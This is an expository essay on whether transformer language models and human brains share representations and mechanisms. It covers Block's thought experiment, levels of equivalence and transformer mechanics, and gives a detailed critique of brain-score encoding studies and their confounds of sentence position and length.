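# Whether transformer language models and humans share internal structure

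## What it would mean for a language model and a person to share internal structure

A language model is a computer program that calculates the probability of each possible next word in a text and writes by picking one word after another. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network made up of very many simple arithmetical units. The settings of these units come from training on text, not from rules a programmer wrote. Language models now write and converse much as competent speakers do. The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writes of a "post-Turing test era", referring to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its typed answers from a person's.

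Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether language models and people work alike inside. A system's internal structure consists of its representations and mechanisms. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later processing can use. A mechanism is the sequence of causal steps that produces an output, together with the parts that carry out those steps. Psychologists care whether this structure is shared because a model that worked as people do could stand in for them in experiments that nobody may run on a human brain. People who try to explain a model's behaviour care because they tend to borrow the vocabulary of human thought, which may not fit.

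Similar outputs do not entail similar processes, so we cannot infer from models' humanlike language that they probably produce it by a process similar to ours. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, notes that people also make the reverse inference, concluding from a fluent machine that human thought must be a kind of text prediction. That inference is invalid for the same reason.

### Block's machine

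The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic demonstration in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines the set of all strings of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is finite because English has a finite number of words and an hour limits how many can be typed. A large team keeps only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second party always answers sensibly, and a machine stores them. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the full hour, whatever the questioner types. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought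 of them.

Nobody could build a lookup table that stored a reply to every possible conversation. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^4000 strings of a thousand words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. But the argument depends only on whether such a table can be described coherently, and it can. Two systems could therefore agree in every reply they give or would have given, and still differ completely in how they arrive at them.

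Block wanted to define intelligence, and his conclusion about that is disputable. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's failing lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The narrower point about mechanism holds whoever is right. Block also warns against making too much of a difference in mechanism. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and publish with us but whose psychology is engineered differently. For example, one system might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into an artificial logical language. Block argues that it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference.

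Language models are not Block's machine, if only because no physical device could store all the strings it needs. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) had models follow invented language rules, such as inserting irrelevant verbs into sentences or translating under made-up rules for vocabulary, word endings and word order, and reports evidence of abstraction that goes through meaning. That also rules out stored replies, but it leaves many other possible mechanisms, most of them unlike ours.

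Behaviour on well-chosen test sentences can rule out more of the possible mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, use the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A program that looked only at the preceding word, "cabinet", would favour "is". GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few sentences of this sort, so it must somehow track the subject across the intervening words. We can't tell from the probabilities how it does this, or whether people do it in the same way.

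### Weak and strong equivalence

In the standard terms, which come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, running on the same basic operations. David Marr, who studied vision, drew a related distinction between three levels at which one can describe any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementational level covers how these are physically realized.

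Two programs for computing Fibonacci numbers show how these ideas fit together. In the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. To find the twentieth number, 6,765, one program keeps the last two numbers, adds them, drops the older one and repeats, which takes 18 additions. The other computes the nineteenth and eighteenth numbers separately, splitting each of those in the same way, and adds them. It recomputes the same small cases many times, so it needs 6,764 additions. The two programs are identical at the computational level because they give the same number for each position in the series. This makes them weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because their algorithms differ.

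A clerk who follows the first program's procedure with a pencil shares an algorithm with the computer but differs from it in physical form. To meet Pylyshyn's full standard, the two must also share basic operations, which they don't if the computer adds two numbers in a single operation while the clerk works column by column and carries. Marr's scheme has no separate place for this difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier proposals to split the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it, and adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Timing might reveal the difference between the two programs from outside, because the second slows down far more steeply than the first as the position in the series rises. This is why psychologists measure how long people take as well as what they answer.

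Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser match in features of the process, such as trial and revision. In the philosophy of science, one rule holds that a model explains something only if its parts map onto parts of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) suggests that this rule may be too strict for present-day computational neuroscience. Both standards raise the problem of choosing a level of detail. A claim that a model and a person share a mechanism means little until its author specifies that level, because both Fibonacci programs "add earlier numbers" if described coarsely enough, and no two brains are alike if described finely enough.

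*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) warns that researchers cannot always limit a claim of likeness to the computational level. If they take word probabilities from whichever model best fits human data, their choice of model is already a choice of algorithm.

Even weak equivalence is hard to establish, because it covers all inputs and an experiment samples only a few. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted behaviour on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that it often still fit people's choices after testers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People's choices depend on what the instructions mean, but Centaur's fit apparently came from something else.

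### How a transformer produces a word

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A large model has dozens of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position, number by number, with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and adds up the products; a high total means a good match. The weight on an earlier position j is then

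exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d),

where q is the query, k_j the key at position j, d their length, and the sum runs over all positions up to the current one. The values, averaged with these weights, flow to the current position. In "The keys to the cabinet", such a step could carry the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to the place where the verb is due. Several of these comparisons, the attention heads, run side by side. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function such as setting negative results to zero, and multiplies again. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector it received. The running total that passes up the stack is the residual stream.

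After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula like the one above turns the scores into probabilities. Futrell (2026), in lecture slides, illustrates this with "Colorless green ideas", the opening of Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence, and gives probabilities for possible next tokens, such as 0.3 for "sleep", 0.2 for "are", 0.1 for "live" and 0.05 for "suddenly". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets all the learned numbers by adjusting them little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text, which runs to trillions of tokens for the largest models. Developers then usually train the model further on answers that people prefer and on tasks with checkable results.

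### Where people differ

A listener hears a few words a second, in order, and cannot replay them. People interpret speech as they hear it, remember the gist, and soon forget most of the exact wording. Much of this processing happens in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond selectively to language. Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Lost in Translation* that this network is highly recurrent, with feedback connections throughout and extensive communication between regions, whereas signals in a transformer pass through the layers in one direction. They add that people learn language by seeing, acting and interacting with other people, and keep learning all their lives. By common estimates, a child has encountered perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, a tiny fraction of the number used to train a large model.

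Some of these contrasts concern only physical form. Neurons send spikes and chemical signals, while chips multiply numbers. Another contrast of this kind is that a transformer can process a whole prompt at once, while a listener goes word by word. Parallel processing saves time without changing the algorithm, because in the usual design each position draws only on earlier ones, so processing the tokens one at a time would give the same result.

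Transformers and people differ in how they remember earlier words, and this is a difference in their algorithms. A transformer keeps the vectors for every earlier token in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in, and can use a word from thousands of tokens back as directly as the last one. A person's memory is small and lossy, so a procedure that suits one kind of memory may be useless with the other. The difference may still be smaller than it looks. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on the earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite work that finds transformers closer than expected to some models of human working memory. In such models, the current word retrieves earlier ones by their features, and a transformer does something similar when it matches queries against keys.

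Recurrence is harder to classify. A loop that runs a fixed number of times does the same computation as a stack with that many layers, so we can tell little about the algorithm from the wiring diagram alone. It does matter for the algorithm that a transformer has a fixed number of steps for each token, while a reader can take longer over a hard word or go back. A model can take more steps only by writing more tokens and reading them back as input.

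How a system learned is not part of the algorithm it ends up running, so two systems could learn the same algorithm in different ways. Their learning histories do affect how likely this is, and the main arguments differ over that likelihood.

### Reasons to expect a match, and reasons not to

The main argument that language models and people share internal structure rests on the contravariance principle. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, and so the more alike any two systems that succeed will be. For example, many different small networks can tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of the real world into a thousand kinds of object. Using language well is surely a hard task, and people and models both do it. Linguists sometimes make a similar argument about grammar. *Finding Structure in Language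 Models* (2024) describes it as encouraging that models form abstractions like those of linguistic theory, since this suggests that the theory may have picked the correct ones.

The principle began as an informal idea, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved versions of it for artificial networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish two kinds of match at a given layer. In the looser kind, a linear map (weighted sums plus constants) turns one network's activations into the other's. In the stricter kind, individual units pair off one to one, apart from a change of scale. Suppose two networks match in the looser way at two neighbouring layers, the earlier of which has d units. If no network of their design can do the task with fewer than m active, useful units in that earlier layer, then at least a fraction m/d of its units must match in the stricter way. A hard task raises m towards d.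 Another theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of these match in the looser way at the last layer, they must also match at the layer before, and so on back through the network, except in settings that have probability zero. In transformers, single units pair off inside the attention and MLP parts but not in the residual stream, where only the looser match spreads.

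The theorems are a real advance on intuition, and other researchers have found that separately trained networks often converge. But they apply to people only under assumptions that nobody has yet checked. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains or large artificial networks are close to minimal, and whether training steers networks towards the exceptional settings. The theorems also concern two networks with the same task. A transformer in training predicts text, while a child is trying to understand and be understood, and it is far from obvious that these are the same task.

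In a commentary on the first of Futrell and Mahowald's articles, the linguist Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language. He thinks language is hard because it breaks down into very distinct subproblems, unlike visual object recognition. As counterexamples to the principle, he cites the two ways of computing the Fibonacci series, and sharks and dolphins, which face similar problems in catching prey but solve them differently, sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. He also imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who evolved separately from us for billions of years. Within a year of landing, they absorb nearly everything humans have written, become superb conversationalists, and let scientists probe their "brain-boxes" at will. Resnik sees no reason to expect human mechanisms in the boxes, and he calls expecting them because the aliens talk so well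 the "argument from amazingness". Medical researchers, by contrast, study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferret and human lungs are alike, he points out.

Futrell and Mahowald accept the thought experiment but draw a different conclusion from it. They expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because they read the psycholinguistic evidence as showing that people handle syntax, meaning and context together rather than as separate subproblems. They grant that convergence in theory need not happen in fact. In their version of the thought experiment, dolphin scientists who found a supply of sharks with easily probed brains would learn a great deal about what catching prey requires, and would have to ask whether some more abstract description covers both animals. This is a good argument for studying models, but it does not answer Resnik's question, because the dolphins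 could learn the same things from an animal whose mechanism is nothing like their own.

A last argument against the inference, the mimicry argument, is that developers train models on human text, so the models would produce human-like text whatever their internal structure. In one version, Richardson and colleagues observe that the training data contain the finished products of thought, such as papers and published code, but very little of the false starts and revisions that led to them. In another, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) add in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that models go through a second round of optimization. Laboratories compare large numbers of models on benchmarks, many of which test the sentence contrasts that linguists care about, and continue developing the models that score best. Because engineers have selected for this likeness to humans, it is weak evidence of shared internal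 structure.

In terms of probability, what human-like text does to the odds that a model shares our mechanism depends on a ratio:

P(human-like text | shared mechanism) / P(human-like text | different mechanism).

If training on human text would produce human-like text whether or not the model shares internal structure with people, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observation barely changes the odds of shared structure. The contravariance principle implies that the denominator, the probability of human-like text without shared structure, is small, because few mechanisms of any sort could do so well. The mimicry argument implies that it is large. Even if it is fully correct, the mimicry argument only removes evidence for shared structure and gives no reason to think that the mechanisms differ.

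*Modelling Language* (2024) answers the charge that language models are models only of their training corpus. Compressing a photograph aims to reproduce one image, whereas training a language model aims to predict text it has not seen. To do that well, the model has to learn the conventions behind all the texts a language allows. This argument seems right, but it shows only that the model is a model of a language. Whether it is also a model of the people who speak the language is in dispute, and more conversation with it will not settle that.

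### Two questions and four methods

Research that looks inside models can address whether a model and a person share representations or mechanisms, and whether researchers can interpret a model correctly even if it shares neither with a person. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. Block's machine shares no internal structure with a human speaker, yet a single paragraph explains it completely. The human brain has human structure by definition, yet researchers still understand it poorly. A nonhuman mechanism does carry a particular risk, because an investigator who expects a human procedure may find signs of one and stop looking.

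Most of the evidence comes from four methods. An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations; its brain score measures how well it predicts recordings that were not used to fit it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar the responses to each pair of items are within each system, then correlates the two sets of similarities. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change or remove an internal component and observe the effect on the output.

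The first two methods compare representations, but Tosato and colleagues caution that systems with similar representations can transform them by different operations. Transformers and older recurrent networks both produce activations that correlate with brain activity, though they compute in different ways. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Interventions give the most direct evidence about the mechanism, and they have a counterpart in neurology, where strokes, surgery and electrical stimulation disturb parts of the brain. Tosato and colleagues argue that if comparable disturbances had comparable effects in a model and in people, that would suggest a shared algorithm.

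## Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

Researchers most often compare a language model's internals with a person's by giving both the same sentences and testing whether the model's activations predict the person's brain activity, which they do. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) found the predictions so good that, in *The neural architecture of language*, they suggested AI engineers might be converging on designs that capture key aspects of how the mind and brain process language. Later researchers have mostly confirmed that models predict brain activity, but they have also found that simple features of the text, such as a sentence's position in a passage, account for much of the models' success on the three datasets behind the 2021 claim.

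### From a sentence to a score

Schrimpf and colleagues gave most weight to a dataset in which ten people read short passages, one sentence at a time, in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and its level rises and falls a few seconds after neural activity does. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and each person read it three times. Averaging the responses across the three readings gives one number per sentence for each voxel. The researchers kept only the voxels in the language network, which they located in each person by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords.

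The language model receives the same text. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers and represents each token at each layer by 1,600 numbers. The scanner data contain one response per sentence, so the experimenter has to reduce each sentence's token vectors to one, by taking the last token's vector, averaging them all or summing them. The choice of method turned out to affect the results.

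The experimenter then fits a separate encoding model for each voxel. Its predicted response to sentence s is

ŷ_s = b + w_1 x_s1 + w_2 x_s2 + … + w_1600 x_s1600,

where x_s1 to x_s1600 are the activations for that sentence, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The passages come from two experiments, one with 384 sentences and one with 243, so there are far more weights than sentences. Ordinary regression can then reproduce every response it was fitted to, noise included, and learn little that carries over to new sentences. Ridge regression reduces this problem by choosing the weights that minimize

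Σ_s (y_s − ŷ_s)² + λ Σ_j w_j²,

where y_s is the measured response. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Experimenters pick λ by trying out several values on sentences they have set aside for the purpose.

The test uses sentences that played no part in the fitting. One measure of success is the correlation r between predicted and measured responses. Another is the out-of-sample R²,

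R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the encoding model) / (mean squared error of always predicting the training average).

An R² of 0 means the activations predicted the voxel's response no better than its average would, and a negative value means they predicted it worse. Schrimpf and colleagues used r, repeated the procedure for every layer and reported the result for the best layer.

Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. Schrimpf and colleagues therefore estimated a noise ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others, then extrapolating to an infinitely large group of participants. This gave a ceiling of 0.32 for the passages. The brain score is the correlation divided by the ceiling, so a score of 100% on this dataset means a correlation of about 0.32, which corresponds to roughly a tenth of the variance in the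 recordings. For comparison, they cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the monkey visual system.

The ceiling removes noise, but it does not separate responses to language from other responses that people's brains share. If every reader's response drops towards the end of a passage, other readers' responses will predict that drop, and so will any model whose activations reflect position in the passage.

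### The result of 2021

Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models. The simplest, such as GloVe, assign each word the same vector wherever it appears. The others, recurrent networks and transformers, represent words in context. Besides the passages, the team used two other datasets. In one, five people read 52 isolated eight-word sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded their neural activity directly (electrocorticography, or ECoG). In the other, five people listened to eight stories of about five minutes each in an fMRI scanner. The ceilings for these two datasets were even lower, at 0.17 and 0.20 respectively.

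GPT2-XL came close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and reached 32% on the stories. GloVe did poorly on all three. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction also shapes comprehension in the brain.

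Their oddest finding was that an untrained GPT2-XL, whose weights are random, still averaged about 51% across the three datasets, only about 20% below the trained one. Giving each word a random vector of the same size, without a transformer, yielded less than 15% on average. The team suggested that the transformer architecture by itself produces something like the brain's representations, and compared engineers' search for better architectures to evolution.

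If that were right, it would be important evidence for shared internal structure. The mimicry argument would not apply, because an untrained model has seen no human text to mimic.

### A baseline that contains no language

The problem was how Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test sentences. They used shuffled splits, setting aside a fifth of the sentences at a time without regard to which passage each came from, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training set while the second was in the test set. fMRI responses that are close in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. An encoding model can therefore do well on the second sentence by predicting something in between the responses to its neighbours, which only requires activations that are similar for neighbouring sentences.

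Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, built a baseline that encodes which sentences are neighbours but nothing about their words. They gave each sentence in the experiment its own column of numbers, with a 1 in the row for that sentence and 0 elsewhere, and then blurred each 1 over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in the columns for that passage (invented numbers), and 0 in all the others. With shuffled splits, the baseline predicted the fMRI responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments.

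Beating a model is not the same as explaining its success, since the two could be predicting different parts of the signal. To measure the overlap, Feghhi and colleagues fitted a regression on both sets of features together and calculated

Ω = [1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model] × 100%.

The difference R²_both − R²_baseline is the variance that the language model explains beyond the baseline. Dividing it by R²_model, the variance that the language model explains alone, gives the share of that variance that the baseline doesn't explain. Ω is the remaining share, which the baseline explains too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the language model alone explains 0.10 of the variance, the baseline alone 0.08, and the two together 0.11. The language model then adds 0.03, which is 30% of its 0.10, so Ω is 70%.

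The actual figures were 81.5% in the experiment with 384 sentences and 62.7% in the one with 243. Before calculating them, Feghhi and colleagues corrected for voxels where adding the baseline made the predictions worse, as extra features sometimes do.

A high Ω shows that two sets of features predict the same variance, but not why. Neighbouring sentences are usually about the same topic, so some of the variance that the baseline predicts is probably a response to language. Shuffled splits make it impossible to separate this response from the rest of the variance the baseline predicts, which is a good reason to stop using them.

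The remedy is to use contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages. The baseline's score then falls to zero, because its numbers for one passage are unrelated to its numbers for any other. GPT2-XL's score also falls but stays above zero. The choice of split also changes which layers predict the brain responses best. GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so the choice of split could nearly reverse a conclusion about which stage of processing is most brain-like.

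### What sentence length and position explain

Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues returned to the untrained GPT2-XL and compared it with two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. These features accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found no voxel that was better predicted with the untrained model than without it.

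Even with random weights, GPT-2's activations can reflect a sentence's position in a passage and its length. The model adds to each token a vector for its position in the text. These vectors are random before training but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar activations. The activations reflect length because the MLP's non-linear function turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. When the experimenter adds up the activations for a sentence's tokens, this surplus grows with every word. Neither effect involves processing language, so the untrained model's score can't be used to answer the mimicry argument.

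The trained model does better than length and position. Feghhi and colleagues added further features to the baseline, simplest first, and recalculated the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the baseline accounted for:

| Features in the baseline | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| plus a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
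| plus a separate vector for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The largest step comes from fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context. Feghhi and colleagues derived these vectors from a transformer, but GloVe vectors did about as well. All these percentages are shares of a small total, since GPT2-XL alone explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the responses.

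Fixed word vectors place "doctor" near "nurse" and far from "gravel". If such vectors predict brain activity, the brain probably represents some of the same relations between meanings. But a table of word vectors has no attention heads or layers, so if it can nearly match a transformer's score, that score is poor evidence that the brain processes words in anything like the way a transformer does.

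### More models, and a milder title

The same group extended the analysis to more than 40 models, all three datasets and all three ways of combining tokens. Their study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. It confirmed that shuffled splits were a problem on all three datasets, though less so for the electrode recordings, where the baseline accounted for just over half of what GPT2-XL explained.

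With contiguous splits, most of the 2021 comparisons between models did not hold. Transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer had a consistent advantage over transformers that use the words on both sides, or over modern recurrent networks. Part of the earlier advantage came from using only the last token of each sentence. Even with contiguous splits, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than two-sided ones in 51.1% of comparisons on the passages when only the last token was used, but in fewer than 10% when the tokens' activations were averaged or added. The last token in these sentences is always a full stop. In a left-to-right model, it is the only token that can draw on the whole sentence, which may be why the method suited those models.

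The relationship between brain scores and next-word prediction remained significant only if the comparison included the fixed-vector models, which are bad at both. Among models that use context, it disappeared on all three datasets when each model was scored with its best method of combining tokens. Models that use context still scored consistently higher than fixed word vectors, as they had in 2021.

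Context may explain less of even this advantage than it seems to. A baseline of position and word rate (the number of words per sentence or scan) predicted brain activity about as well as the contextual models on the isolated sentences and better than them on the stories. Position, word rate and GloVe together accounted for more than 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained on the passages. Position alone accounted for more than 80% on the sentences, and position and word rate accounted for nearly all of it on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these baselines improved prediction significantly in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the regions in the story data. Three other language models, one of them recurrent, gave similar results.

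The figure for the stories deserves little weight. Hadidi and colleagues warn that GPT2-XL explains so little variance there that Ω becomes unstable. If a hypothetical model explained 0.002 of the variance, an error of 0.001 in what it adds to the baseline would move Ω by 50 percentage points. Hadidi and colleagues also concede that small datasets may put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression on thousands of noisy features overfits more easily than a regression on five.

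Word position can also be more than a confound. In the electrode data, activity at many sites climbs from word to word, which the researchers who first described it interpreted as the reader building up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts words will predict this climb whether it is caused by the growing meaning or just the passage of time. The baseline and the language model may therefore both be tracking something real about comprehension, and which of them describes it better cannot be determined from the data.

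The preprint had a harsher title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and attributed the theoretically interesting connections on these datasets largely to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The journal version concludes only that "some apparent alignment" arose this way, and states that it is not criticizing the field as a whole.

### A defence of the method

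In June 2025, Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses encoding models in his own research, had asked for such a change in tone in a long assessment of the preprint (Nastase 2025, *Open reviews*). He called the paper "unequivocally correct" about the methodological missteps, but worried that readers would reject a whole research programme because of errors in one line of papers.

Nastase therefore went through other studies and found that many had tested their encoding models properly. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King used contiguous splits, Alexander Huth's group typically held out an entire story, and as far as he could tell, all the studies he had worked on with Uri Hasson also avoided the problem. He admits this was a biased selection from papers he knew. But the count in the later journal article supports him, since only one of 28 language studies using other datasets had shuffled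 its splits.

Nastase also objects that the three datasets are small and rather odd. Isolated sentences and four-sentence passages barely test a model's ability to use long contexts. Some of the results that had failed to replicate do hold on larger datasets. Caucheteux and King found that brain scores rise with a model's skill at next-word prediction, both in fMRI recordings from about 100 people and in magnetic recordings from 95. Another group found the same in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories.

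Nastase's most technical point concerns the choice of voxels. The test that locates the language network selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences of any kind. An encoding model predicts how a voxel's response varies from one sentence to the next, so a voxel that is always highly active gives it little to predict. Selecting voxels this way might favour baselines like position and word rate, though Nastase says he does not know whether it does. Hadidi and colleagues list this among the limitations in the published version.

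The two sides agree on the splits but differ more over confounds. Holding out whole stories does not settle the dispute over confounds, because a feature such as position can predict brain activity as well in a new story as in one used for training. Nastase points out that many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate and for the sounds of speech. Hadidi and colleagues say that controls for position are much rarer. They credit Huth's group with first noticing the problem, in a 2023 study. Brain responses drifted during the first 100 seconds of each story, so the group removed that stretch from the test data. The larger studies are clearly better evidence that models predict brain activity, but it is less clear how much of their scores would remain after a thorough control for position.

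### Three languages, one pattern

Changing the language is one way to find out what a brain score depends on. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 of them in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The book takes a little over an hour and a half to read aloud and is the kind of long, natural story that Nastase wanted. The models were mainly versions of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers tested the regression on segments of the story that they had not used to fit it.

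The models predicted brain activity in all three languages, mostly in the same places: the classical language areas, regions that integrate information over longer stretches, and some structures below the cortex. The predictions are therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of English.

Yang and colleagues then tested three explanations that would have made the brain score informative about mechanism. One was that the order of layers mirrors a hierarchy in the cortex, so that early layers best predict regions close to auditory input and later layers best predict regions that handle meaning over longer stretches. Several earlier studies had reported this pattern, but Yang and colleagues found that the map of well-predicted regions hardly changed from layer to layer.

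A second explanation is that models predict the brain because they represent words in context. Contextual activations explained some variance that fixed word vectors did not, but they did not consistently outperform them. The last explanation is that the brain score reflects a quantity that changes through the layers. The team tested surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is, and intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Neither rose and fell across the layers as the brain score did.

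Yang and colleagues conclude that the model and the brain share fairly stable information, probably in large part about word meanings, and that a good fit is little evidence of shared computation. This is plausible because the residual stream carries much of the information in the early layers through to the late ones, where a regression can find it. The flat pattern is also weak evidence against a hierarchy in the brain, since a regression that can pick out word meanings at any depth may be poor at distinguishing layers. The team also averaged the signal over 416 large regions, which could hide finer differences.

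Encoding models can transfer from one language to another. Yang and colleagues report that Andrea de Varda and colleagues showed this in a study of brain responses to 21 languages, using multilingual language models. Successful transfer means that the regression relies on something that survives translation, which excludes the sound and spelling of particular words. This makes transfer a strict test of generality. But translation preserves a sentence's position in a story and usually its approximate length, as well as its meaning, so transfer results still need the same baselines as any other brain score.

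### A few dozen dimensions

A high brain score also does not show how much of the model contributes to the prediction. Paris and Finn (2026) measured this in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, using three datasets of people listening to natural speech. Two were recorded with electrodes inside the skull, one from nine people who heard a half-hour podcast and one from three who watched the film *Cars 2*. The third consists of fMRI recordings from eight people who listened to stories. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with a randomly initialized GPT-2 as a control.

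Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression, which begins with an ordinary encoding model for all the electrodes or voxels at once. From its predictions, they extracted the few patterns that accounted for most of the variation and traced each back to a direction in the language model's activations, meaning a weighted sum of its units. They then kept only the best k directions, fitted a new encoding model to them, and tested it on held-out data. By increasing k, they could see how many directions the prediction needs.

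Between 1% and 3% of the model's dimensions were enough to recover the full score. For GPT2-XL, that is 16 to 48 of its 1,600 dimensions. On the podcast, the average across models and layers was 20. These dimensions differ from the directions in which the activations vary most, which are the ones principal component analysis keeps. Predicting equally well with those generally took hundreds of dimensions. A linear regression therefore can't find a counterpart in the recordings for most of the variation inside the model.

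The few directions that matter generalize across people. Paris and Finn left out one participant, chose the directions using everyone else, and then fitted only the final weights to the person left out. A few dozen directions were again enough. The directions transferred only partially between datasets, and they transferred less well when the language of the two stimuli differed more.

The information in the directions fits less well with the idea of a shared language code. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to decode from the directions than from an equal number of principal components. Hadidi and colleagues found the same role for word position in short passages and isolated sentences, so it also extends to natural speech. Even the loudness of the voice was easier to decode, although the language models had received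 only a written transcript. This is presumably because speakers stress some words more than others, so loudness is correlated with properties of the text. Because so many features of natural speech are correlated, a successful prediction does not show which of them the brain is responding to.

The answer also depends on the recording method. Across all the features tested, the profiles of the two electrode datasets were similar (r = 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI profile (r = −0.11 and −0.12). If a brain score measured the overlap between a model and the brain itself, one would expect similar profiles from both methods.

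Paris and Finn leave open why so few dimensions suffice. The recordings may be too coarse to contain more than a few dozen dimensions of signal, in which case the models might match the brain much more fully than anyone can currently measure. Or the recordings may contain more signal than the models can predict, because the models lack part of what the brain represents. The data fit both explanations, but only the first would favor shared structure.

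The small number of dimensions does help answer a different objection, that a regression with thousands of features could fit anything. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) also finds that the correlation between models and fMRI responses persists after dimensionality reduction, and that it appears only for models trained on human language. This suggests that the match depends on something the models learned. But it also depends on the models receiving each word's position. That may be because word order matters for meaning, or because position itself predicts brain activity well.

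### What a good fit licenses

Researchers who accept these findings can still disagree about what they mean. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) offer an optimistic interpretation in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They argue that rule-based systems were adequate for narrow, well-defined problems but could not handle how much meaning depends on context. Language models succeed, they say, because they learn from statistics to encode every kind of linguistic structure in a single high-dimensional space. They see this as closely parallel to a neural population code, in which the joint activity of many neurons carries information and no single neuron stands for a word or a rule.

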